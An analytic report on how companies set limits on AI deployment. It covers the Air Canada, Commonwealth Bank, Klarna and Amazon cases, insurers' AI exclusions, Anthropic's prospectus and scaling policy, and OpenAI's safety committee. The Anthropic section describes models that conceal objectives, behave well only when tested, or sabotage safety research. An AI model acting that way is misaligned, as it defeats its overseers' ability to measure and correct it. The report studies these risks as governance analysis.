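In November 2022, Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book flights to Toronto after a grandmother's death. The site's chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying the ticket. The airline's policy, on a page linked in the same answer, ruled out claims after travel, and Air Canada refused Moffatt a refund.

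In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before British Columbia's small-claims tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether from a chatbot or an ordinary page. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

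Damages of about C$651 are trivial for an airline, but a chatbot can give the same wrong answer to many people. If 1,000 other passengers had relied on that answer and lost as much, their damages would have totalled about C$651,000. A company could therefore set its tolerance for such errors in money as well as in percentages.

Air Canada's only known response came in February 2023, when a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and told Moffatt that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The ruling does not record whether the airline made the update or whether any director heard about the case. The tribunal noted that Air Canada had provided no information about the nature of its chatbot. Moffatt used it almost three weeks before ChatGPT's release, so it may have picked from prewritten answers. The ruling helps show who is liable for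 a chatbot's mistakes, but it is weak evidence about generative AI.

### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI "voice bot". *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot* (Crozier, 2025) describes a system that triages incoming calls. The bank expected it to reduce calls by 2,000 a week, but they increased, according to The Market Online's *'Not redundant'* (2025). The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* says that management scrambled to offer overtime and put team leaders on the phones.

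The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. On August 21 the bank reversed the cuts. In a statement quoted by the Cootamundra Herald, it admitted that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". Staff could keep their jobs, move to other roles or leave. *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025) reports that the chief executive, Matt Comyn, told the Australian Financial Review the bank had apologised to the staff. The bank did not publish a figure for the cost.

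The bank's reversal limited the job cuts but not its use of AI. Its admission was about how many staff it needed, so it does not show that the bot gave wrong answers. Calls may have risen for some other reason. It is also unclear how much the bot relied on generative AI.

Even so, the bank could have turned its measurable forecast into a limit, for example by promising to keep the 45 jobs until calls had fallen by 2,000 a week for three months. Instead, the people answering the phones noticed that the forecast was wrong, and their union challenged it. The visible pressure on the bank came from this labour dispute rather than from bank supervisors.

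### Klarna's return to human agents

Klarna, which lets shoppers pay in instalments, made much bigger claims for its AI. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI was doing as much work as 700 full-time employees and handling two thirds of its customer service chats. Fortune (2024) reported that Klarna expected the assistant to improve that year's profit by $40 million. Conversations took two minutes on average, down from 11, and repeat inquiries had dropped by 25%, which Klarna attributed to fewer errors.

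Klarna was still private but was preparing to sell shares in the US. In its Form F-1, the registration statement that foreign companies file with the SEC before such a sale, it told investors that it had launched the assistant "to improve customer support". Fintech Takes, a newsletter on financial technology, quotes this passage and reports that the company's spending on customer service and operations fell from $287 million in 2022 to $240 million in 2023 and $203 million in 2024.

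These figures suggest that the assistant mattered less than Klarna's announcement implied. Costs fell by 16% in the year before the launch and by 15%, or $37 million, in 2024, the year of the launch. That total saving was slightly less than the profit improvement Klarna had forecast from the assistant alone. The assistant may still have saved a lot if costs would otherwise have risen, but the totals cannot show that.

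In 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that this had hurt service quality, according to EMARKETER's *Klarna backtracks AI customer service plans*. Klarna would bring in human agents again. That September, as the company listed its shares in New York, he told Reuters that it may have gone too far in using AI to cut costs (*Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots*, 2025).

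EMARKETER reports that Klarna's new agents would replace the "few thousand human agents" it already hired through outside firms. They would not replace the chatbot, so the change was smaller than the headlines suggested. Klarna gave customers better access to a person, but it did not announce an error threshold or a type of question that the chatbot could no longer answer. The chief executive explained the decision in public, but the board's role in it is unknown.

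Klarna's numbers also show that a company can measure a chatbot extensively and still miss the problem. A customer who gives up after two minutes and does not contact the company again counts as a success on both conversation length and repeat contacts. A risk indicator for customer service would have to include something harder to collect, such as whether a sample of customers had their problems solved.

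### Amazon's outages

In its annual report, filed in February 2026, Amazon (2026) said that it experiences "occasional system interruptions and delays" that make its websites slow or unavailable. The risk factor lists causes such as extreme weather, computer viruses, break-ins and operational failures, but does not mention AI. In other risk factors, Amazon warns that its use of AI may lead to copyright claims or fail to pay off, and describes its adoption of AI as part of an expansion that strains its systems.

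Amazon had already had a small incident in December 2025, when a tool that cloud customers use to track their spending stopped working in one of the company's 39 geographic regions. The Financial Times linked the interruption to Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. Amazon blamed "misconfigured access controls" and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool. It received no customer inquiries about the interruption but still introduced safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to the live systems that customers use.

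The March 2026 outages were more serious because they disrupted orders on Amazon's retail site. According to the Financial Times, an internal document for a meeting about the outages originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that the reference was gone by the time of the meeting.

Amazon disputed this account. It said that none of the incidents involved code written by AI and that only one involved AI tools, when an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon described the cause as unrelated to AI because its systems had let one team's mistake spread further than it should have. Better containment would have reduced the damage, but the tool's advice was still wrong, so the incident involved model unreliability as well as human error.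 Amazon's account gives no figure for lost orders.

Amazon and the press also disagree about what limit followed. The Decoder, summarising the Financial Times, reported that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted change. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that they did not need this approval. NDTV, drawing on internal documents that Business Insider obtained, describes another measure. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president for e-commerce services, announced a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 critical systems. Engineers had to get two reviews and document their changes before deploying them.

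These reports can be reconciled, because Amazon denied having special approval rules for engineers who use AI, while the reset apparently covered changes to those systems regardless of how engineers had produced them. The reset was also a better response to the incident Amazon described. A rule about AI-written code would not have applied, because a person acted on the AI's advice. Two reviewers might have caught the mistake without knowing where it came from. Requiring two reviewers also delays harmless changes, which may be why Amazon made the reset temporary.

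Amazon disclosed very little of this in its next quarterly report, filed on April 30 (Amazon, 2026). The risk factor on system interruptions had the same wording as in February and still did not mention AI or the new reviews.

This probably did not break any disclosure rule. Amazon acknowledged in its warning that interruptions happen, so it is hard to accuse the company of presenting a past failure as hypothetical. The risk factors section also opens with a statement that past events appear only as examples. The outages were also small for a company of this size. Amazon's net sales for the quarter were $181.5 billion, up 17% from a year earlier. That is about $2 billion a day, so losing a full day of sales across every business would have cost it about 1% of the quarter's total, and many customers would have come back to buy later.

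It is much less clear whether the board played any part. In its April proxy statement, Amazon (2026) assigns oversight of operational risk to the audit committee and AI governance to the nominating and corporate governance committee. An outage that starts with bad advice from an AI tool could fall under either committee. The governance committee includes the AI researcher Andrew Ng, so it should be able to ask good questions, but it met only four times in 2025. The proxy statement's description of risk oversight does not mention the outages or any tolerance for AI errors.

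The deleted reference matters for the same reason. If the first version of the document was right, a director who received only the second would not have known that AI-assisted changes were part of a pattern. On Amazon's account, the deletion corrected an error before it misled the meeting. Nobody outside the company can tell which account is right, or whether directors saw either version. To avoid this uncertainty, a board could ask for a regular count of incidents involving AI tools, using a definition agreed before the next outage.

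### What prompted the changes

| Company | Change after the failure | Who announced it | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada | Noted a wrong answer for correction | A company representative | A customer's complaint |
| Commonwealth Bank | Kept 45 jobs | The bank and its chief executive | Rising calls and a labour dispute |
| Klarna | Brought back human agents | The chief executive | Poor service after cost cutting |
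| Amazon, December 2025 | Peer review for access to live systems | The company | Misconfigured access |
| Amazon, March 2026 | Two reviews for changes to 335 systems | A senior vice president | Outages, one involving bad AI advice |

Only Amazon's measures clearly meet the definition of a deployment limit, because engineers using AI tools now needed another person's approval to change certain systems. They are also the only measures that limited future failures in systems other than the one that had failed. But Amazon presented neither measure as a limit on AI.

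Publicity makes it harder to tell why the companies responded as they did. Amazon published its explanations in response to newspaper reports, and Commonwealth Bank apologised after weeks of public criticism from the union. But Amazon's code reset was an internal instruction that became public only through a leak, so the outages are a more likely reason for it than publicity. Klarna may have made its admission partly to reassure customers and investors before its share sale.

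Limits on AI that work in advance rarely make the news, so these cases are not evidence that companies set limits only after something goes wrong. If a bank's risk committee had blocked a chatbot that failed a test, there would have been no outage, ruling or apology to report. Amazon also had ordinary code reviews long before March. The four cases show that large companies with well-developed risk departments can put AI into use without an adequate limit, and that executives can repair the damage without telling shareholders whether the board was involved.

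### Insurers' exclusions for generative AI

Insurers could impose limits from outside by refusing to cover a risk or charging more for it. US businesses typically buy commercial general liability insurance, which pays if they injure someone, damage property or commit certain other wrongs, such as defaming a competitor in an advertisement. These policies usually did not mention AI, so it was unclear which AI losses they covered. The law firm Fenwick reports that insurers are now clarifying this, sometimes by explicitly including AI but more often by excluding it.

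The most important exclusions come from the Insurance Services Office, a unit of the data company Verisk that drafts standard wording for the industry. In January 2026 it introduced three optional forms, which MoneyGeek's *Your Business Insurance May Have Dropped AI Coverage in January 2026* lists by number:

- CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI.
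- CG 40 48 removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 applies to separate policies for products and completed work.

The definition of generative AI is broad, covering any machine-based learning system that is trained on data and has "the ability to create content or responses", including text, images and code, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* by Big I, a trade association for insurance agents. A customer chatbot or a tool that suggests wording for an advertisement would meet this definition.

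Some insurers have written their own AI exclusions. Jones Day (2026), which advises policyholders, describes an "Artificial Intelligence Exclusion (Absolute)" that the insurer Berkley designed for policies covering directors and officers, professional errors and the management of employee benefit plans. Directors have a personal interest in this exclusion because they usually rely on directors and officers insurance when shareholders sue them. A board that learned at renewal that its policy no longer covered claims involving AI would have a strong reason to ask how the company was using AI.

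The standard forms would have made little difference in any of the four cases. General liability insurance does not normally cover a customer's purely financial loss, so it would not have paid Moffatt's C$650.88 even without an exclusion. It also does not cover a company's own lost sales, poor service or mistaken job cuts. Jones Day notes that a company may be able to recover under separate cyber or property policies if an AI failure interrupts its business. The exclusions matter more to the insulin pump maker with the dosing assistant, because liability insurance is meant to cover harm such as a patient's injury.

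Nobody yet knows how many policies contain the exclusions. Insurers choose whether to adopt the forms, and MoneyGeek reports that adoption varies by insurer, state and renewal date. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) found in July that insurers were filing more exclusions with regulators. One specialist it interviewed expected "rapid adoption of some version" in most types of insurance, but said that it might not be clear how widely they were used until renewals came in. Jones Day also expects widespread adoption because insurers rely heavily on the standard forms. These forecasts come partly from people who draft the exclusions or advise clients about them, and a filing shows only that an insurer wants the option of using an exclusion.

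It is too early to tell whether the exclusions have led any company to withdraw an AI system or add a human check, because so little is known about adoption. There is no sign that an insurer prompted the changes at Air Canada, Commonwealth Bank, Klarna or Amazon.

In principle, the exclusion could make companies more careful or less. A company without insurance for its AI pays for all the harm the AI causes, so it has more reason to be careful than one whose insurer would pay. But the exclusion applies equally to a pump maker that has a nurse check every dose and one that has no checks, so the insurer does not reward the safer design. A small company might also keep using the AI uninsured and go bankrupt if it injures someone, leaving the victim without compensation.

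An insurer would have more influence if it offered to cover AI on certain conditions. Cyber insurers did this when they began to require multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at login. The pump maker's insurer might similarly require a clinician to approve each dose and the company to retest the assistant after every model update. The insurer would then be setting a deployment limit and would have a financial reason to check that the company kept to it.

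## Anthropic's prospectus and its board-approved safety policy

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a frontier developer, meaning it trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. In its Form S-1, the registration statement a company files before first selling shares to the public, Anthropic warned investors that some losses from AI may be too large for any insurer to cover. It filed the S-1 on October 26, 2026 and listed on Nasdaq on November 19 after raising a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

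Anthropic also publishes the policy it uses to decide which catastrophic risks to take, and its board approves changes to that policy. Less than two weeks after the listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model and paused the general release of new ones. Outsiders can therefore compare the company's written risk appetite with its actions.

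### Warnings about misaligned models

Risk factors fill about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's filing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). They cover competition and regulation, as other prospectuses do, but also the possibility that AI poses "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic acknowledges that some people within the company share this concern.

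The most unusual warnings are about misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. Such a model could "take harmful actions independently and at scale", even inside Anthropic before any customer used it. Claude writes a large and growing share of the company's code and does more and more of its research, including safety research. A misaligned model could undermine that work or plant weaknesses in the training of later models.

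Anthropic also warns that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result". A larger sample of tests would not solve this, though it might for a bank's chatbot. If a model behaves well whenever it can tell it is being tested, more tests only measure its behaviour under testing more precisely, and a key risk indicator based on them could improve while the risk grew.

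Anthropic says that any single insurer, and potentially the whole insurance industry, may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, so most of the cost of a catastrophe would fall on other people.

Nolan's account of the model risks quotes passages on misalignment and on misuse, such as criminals writing malware, and gives less attention to ordinary wrong answers. None of the quoted passages contains an error rate or a tolerance, which is also true of other large companies' AI risk factors. A retailer that uses Claude for its refund assistant would still have to measure the assistant's mistakes itself.

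Anthropic describes some dangers as having already happened. It says that bad actors have used AI in high-profile cyberattacks and that its own models have become better at evading safety techniques. This wording makes the company less vulnerable to suits like those against Alphabet and Facebook.

Critics nevertheless think the filing understates the danger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly, treats misalignment mostly as an ordinary business problem, and plays down how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the filing says little about risks to people other than investors and wants a second prospectus for the public.

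Chakravorti's complaint is mainly about securities law, since an S-1 exists to inform investors. Mowshowitz has the stronger point. According to Nolan, Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity between 10% and 25%, and an investor who read only that AI "could" pose existential risks would probably not guess that the chief executive's estimate was so high. Anthropic's lawyers would have had good reason to leave out a probability that nobody can substantiate. Nolan calls the risk factors perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public, even though they give no such probability.

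### Who controls the board

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a "novel capital and corporate governance structure". As a public benefit corporation, the company must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty lets directors accept lower profits for the sake of safety, but it doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. Under Delaware law, shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the duty, but members of the public cannot sue solely because the company neglected its public purpose.

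Five classes of shares divide up the votes:

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of a majority of directors |
| F | The seven co-founders, through one company | 50.1% of general votes, including on the other directors |
| A | Public investors and others | General matters, one vote per share |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
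| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before the listing, kept these terms. If the founders vote together, public investors cannot outvote them on general matters. A shareholder proposal asking Anthropic to publish its tolerance for wrong answers would therefore need the founders' support to pass. Investors also cannot remove the trust's directors over an expensive safety decision.

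The trust is supposed to be the main check on founders and investors. Anthropic (2026) says it provides "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". The trustees are independent of management, and because they hold no equity, they have less reason to favour a quick launch.

That check was weaker in October 2026 than the trust's right to a majority suggests. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes a board with seven seats, four of them for the trust to fill. One of the four was vacant, so the board had three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by other shareholders. Two of the latter were Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the company's president. The chief executive could break ties, so Dario Amodei would have had the deciding vote if the board had split evenly over a model's release. These were the rules before the listing, and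 the trust could gain its majority by filling the vacant seat.

Another reason for doubt is that the agreement governing the trust is not public, as loops points out, so outsiders cannot check how someone might change or dissolve it. Mowshowitz concludes from the S-1 that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its appointments in 2026 partly support him. Ben Bernanke, who joined in July, led the US Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports that a physicist joined in October. Bernanke knows a great deal about institutions whose failures hurt outsiders, but he would need help to judge whether a model was hiding its objectives.

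*Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), which carries a *Wall Street Journal* article, also calls the trust opaque but reports that it can stop company decisions. Removing directors is a drastic way to object to a single model, but the safety policy gives the trust narrower powers over individual decisions.

### From a promise to pause to version 3.4

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) amounts to a published risk appetite for catastrophic harm, which it defines as harm on the scale of existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. Other policies deal with lesser harms. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* does not cover an assistant that invents a refund policy, even if the assistant misleads many customers.

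The first version of Anthropic's safety policy appeared in September 2023. Anthropic revised it in October 2024 and said it was maintaining its commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". The company had thus promised to stop if a model became dangerous before its safeguards were ready, regardless of what competitors did. The same revision moved away from tests fixed in advance, partly because the best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand.

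Version 3.0, a complete rewrite in February 2026, ended the unconditional promise. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low. It says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic describes a collective action problem in which, if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.

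The argument is coherent, but Anthropic conceded that the situation it used to justify loosening its limit had not yet arisen. It may have been more honest to change the promise early than to break it later under pressure, but the change also removed the clearest test of whether the company would stop when stopping was against its interests.

Two firm commitments to delay remain, both for "highly capable" models, roughly those that can automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If the company has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

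Neither condition is likely to apply often. Amodei has written that leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and Anthropic admits that it will often know too little about its competitors to tell whether a condition is met. Version 3.1, from April 2026, added that the company might also pause in other circumstances. It would "strongly consider" doing so, but it does not commit to it.

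### A threshold the company may soon cross

Version 3.4 of the policy (July 2026) revised the definition of a highly capable model. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

Doubling is a demanding standard because AI progress compounds. In Anthropic's example, developers use three times as much computing power each year and get three times as much out of each unit, for a gain of 9 times. Doubling that rate would fit two years' gains into one, for a gain of 81 times (9 × 9). The company would compare the new rate with the fastest it had seen, without much help from AI, over at least three generations of models. Under the July revision, steady or slowing progress would not meet the threshold,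 even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

On November 2, Anthropic added a risk factor to its S-1 telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the part of the definition concerning accelerated progress (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Few companies tell investors that they are close to a threshold in their own risk policy, and this is far more informative than a general warning that AI is unpredictable.

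If the threshold is crossed, Anthropic plans to respond with unusually ambitious security research, detailed logs of its AI development and systematic tests of Claude's behaviour, but crossing it would not by itself require the company to stop anything. Anthropic recommends that the industry meet a higher standard, with strong arguments that even a well-resourced state could not misuse or steal a model to cause a catastrophe, but it does not promise to halt if it falls short of that standard itself. The numbers in the threshold measure what AI can do. The policy does not set a maximum acceptable probability of harm, so it has no risk tolerance in COSO's sense.

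### Risk Reports and their approval

Anthropic now publishes its assessments in a Risk Report, which is required every three to six months. Each report covers every publicly deployed model, and any internal model whose risks of serious misalignment or automated research are significantly greater than those covered in earlier reports. It describes the evidence, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. If Anthropic starts using a much riskier model internally between reports, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of recognising this, so the model may already be in use when outsiders learn of it.

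The board has more authority over the policy than over most decisions made under it:

| Decision | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the policy | Propose | Approves | Consulted |
| Approve an ordinary Risk Report and the plans that follow from it | Decide | Informed afterwards | Informed afterwards |
| Approve a report in which marginal risk plays a major role | Review and approve | Must also approve | Must also approve |
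| Choose an external reviewer | Propose a choice | Consulted | Must approve |

The Responsible Scaling Officer is an employee responsible for carrying out the policy, so in an ordinary case two members of management decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to release a model. The directors receive the decision, the report and the internal feedback on it, and could presumably intervene, but the policy doesn't require them to vote. Many banks divide the work similarly, but their managers usually work within numerical limits.

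Anthropic must get an external review only when a report covers a highly capable model and the company has removed so much from the public version that a reader could not properly judge the risk. Since April 2026, the trust can also request a review. Reviewers may have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they see nearly everything except what the law prevents the company from sharing. They publish their disagreements but cannot block a model. Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days, which could be after the board and trust have decided, though it hopes to have reviews finished earlier in future.

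At least 200 employees must also receive the full report. They may sometimes be a better safeguard than the formal reviewers, because they know the systems and can report violations anonymously. About once a year, a separate outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but it does not assess whether the resulting decisions were safe.

### How marginal risk changes the limit

Marginal risk is the risk a company adds beyond what other developers already create. For most companies, it is the same as total risk. If the online retailer switches off its refund assistant, for example, the wrong refunds stop. Marginal risk is lower than total risk when someone else's product would cause the same harm anyway.

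Suppose five companies offer equally capable models, any one of which would be enough to help a terrorist group build a biological weapon. Together the models create a 5% chance of an attack each year. If one company withdraws its model, the group uses another, and the chance stays close to 5%. Each company can truthfully say that its marginal risk is almost zero. But if all five rely on this argument, none withdraws its model and the public still faces the whole 5%.

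Judging by marginal risk loosens the limit because a company can accept more risk as its competitors become more reckless, even though its own model is no safer. The company must also estimate what its competitors would do without it, and it has a commercial reason to assume they would do much the same.

The idea has some merit, though. If withdrawing a model wouldn't reduce the chance of an attack, the company would lose money and influence without protecting anyone. When Anthropic relies on this reasoning, it must also disclose how its safeguards compare with those of competitors, how the comparison affected its decision and what it did to encourage regulation. It has promised to acknowledge significant absolute risk even when its marginal contribution is small. A reader of such a report could see both the 5% and the argument for adding to it, so considering marginal risk makes Anthropic's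 reasoning clearer, even though it weakens the limit.

The requirement for board and trust approval is the best protection against abuse of the marginal-risk argument. It applies only if someone decides that marginal risk played a "major role", and the policy leaves judgement calls about its interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If management treated competitors' behaviour as a secondary reason, it could approve the report without a vote. The trust would still see the report and could ask for an external review.

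### The training delay and the release pause

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model, in which it learns from large amounts of data. The company needed the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that someone would have to steal to copy it. No incident had prompted the decision. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents the delay and other measures as first steps towards rules he wants Congress to adopt.

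Amodei also said that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the aim is for safety and security measures to keep up with development. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that, as an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve the capabilities of later models.

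The release pause is an ordinary deployment limit that keeps new models from the public until a condition is met. But the prospectus's most striking warnings are about models that work inside Anthropic, and the pause does not stop that work. Only the 14-day wait restricts it, and only for research on capabilities.

Amodei did not say who decided to delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the relevant paragraph, which begins "We recently decided" and does not mention a vote by the board or the trust. The policy leaves most decisions about training and release to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. It requires approval from the board and trust for some decisions to go ahead, but not for a decision to wait. Management therefore probably made the decision, although Amodei is also a director and may well have consulted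 the other directors.

The policy does not appear to have required the delay either. Neither of its two firm commitments clearly applied, and Amodei describes the delay as voluntary. The policy may still have influenced him. The plans for a highly capable model focus mainly on security and alignment, and Anthropic had just told investors that it might be about to reach that threshold. But the timing alone is not enough to establish that the policy led to the delay.

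Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a much longer international slowdown, estimates that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect is small presumably because other research continues during the delay, so Anthropic can start the training run with better methods than it had in November.

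The same forecasters expect the shorter wait to have a larger effect, because it would apply to every new frontier model. They estimate that if Anthropic kept the 14-day rule throughout a period of rapid AI progress, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. These figures come from a model of events nobody has observed, so their precision is doubtful. They also cover only the delay in capabilities. If the six weeks make the weights much harder to steal, the benefit could be considerable even if progress barely slows.

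Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the delay was much of a sacrifice for Anthropic. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether it was "safety-washing", since the company might have planned to spend those weeks refining models it had already trained. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a false public claim. There is some evidence that the sacrifice was real. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier development to projects such as alignment. The company has also begun working with independent evaluators who have access similar to employees', which the White House accord it signed encourages across the industry. Its previous Risk Report is dated August 2026, so the next is due by about February 2027 and should give more detail.

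Amodei also did not publish a test that the security or alignment work must pass before the delay ends. He could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). After an earlier temporary slowdown, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that developers needed predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". His criticism applies to this delay as well, because Anthropic may have had good reasons to stop, but outsiders still cannot predict when it would stop again.

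Amodei's defence is that a lasting halt would be "infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great and that developers can make it safe, and he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that careful engineering and moderate caution will be enough. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic would accept too much risk even if it followed its policy perfectly.

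Anthropic has kept at least one limit despite heavy pressure. It refused to let the US military use its models for all lawful purposes, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War later designated the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. The company warned investors that the dispute could harm its reputation however the courts rule. This limit covers how customers use Claude and does not come from the catastrophic risk policy, but it shows that Anthropic will sometimes give up business to keep a restriction.

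Anthropic's shares rose on the news of its November announcement, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The company had just raised $81 billion, and customers could still buy its existing models. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors should ask whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. That question will become more pressing as payments come due on the roughly $895 billion Anthropic has committed to spend, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, because the company will owe much of that money whether or not it has a new model to sell.

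## OpenAI's board safety committee and the White House Accord

OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, about two months before Anthropic announced its own delay. OpenAI has a board committee with explicit power to stop a release, so the halt is a good test of whether directors or executives set such limits. The company is still private and files no annual report, so outsiders learn about its risk appetite mainly from its own announcements, the press and promises it made to two state attorneys general. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said it will put off going public until it can "make confident safety decisions", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

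### A committee that can stop a release

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Altman was one of the committee's first members in May 2024 but left that September, when it became independent of management. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once led the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

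The committee's powers became more formal in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. Attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI needed those of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, not to block the change. It promised them that:

- the committee would stay within the nonprofit and oversee safety in both the development and the release of models;
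- the committee could require safety measures, including halting a release, "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release";
- the committee's chair would not sit on the company's board but could attend its meetings and see its safety information;
- the company's directors would consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security matters.

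The second promise is unusual because it lets directors reject a model that has passed every test management set. The fourth is stricter than the duty of Anthropic's directors, who must balance the public's interests against shareholders'. But the committee is only partly independent of the company. When OpenAI restructured, Kolter was the only foundation director not on the company's board, so the others could hear about a delayed product in one meeting and vote on a safety measure in the next.

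It is also unclear whether the committee has ever stopped anything. Kolter declined to say in a November 2025 interview, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. Accounts of its role in ordinary releases differ. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report based on TechCrunch's coverage, describes the committee as having the final say on whether OpenAI releases a model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its 2025 policy on catastrophic risks, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, executives approve or reject its advice, and the board committee "provides oversight of these decisions". The two descriptions are compatible if executives normally decide and the committee can overrule them, in which case a release could go ahead without a committee vote.

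Paul Christiano, a well-known critic of the industry, joined the committee in September 2026. He helped develop the training of language models on human feedback while at OpenAI, left in 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, which implies about 6% a year in the second and third years.

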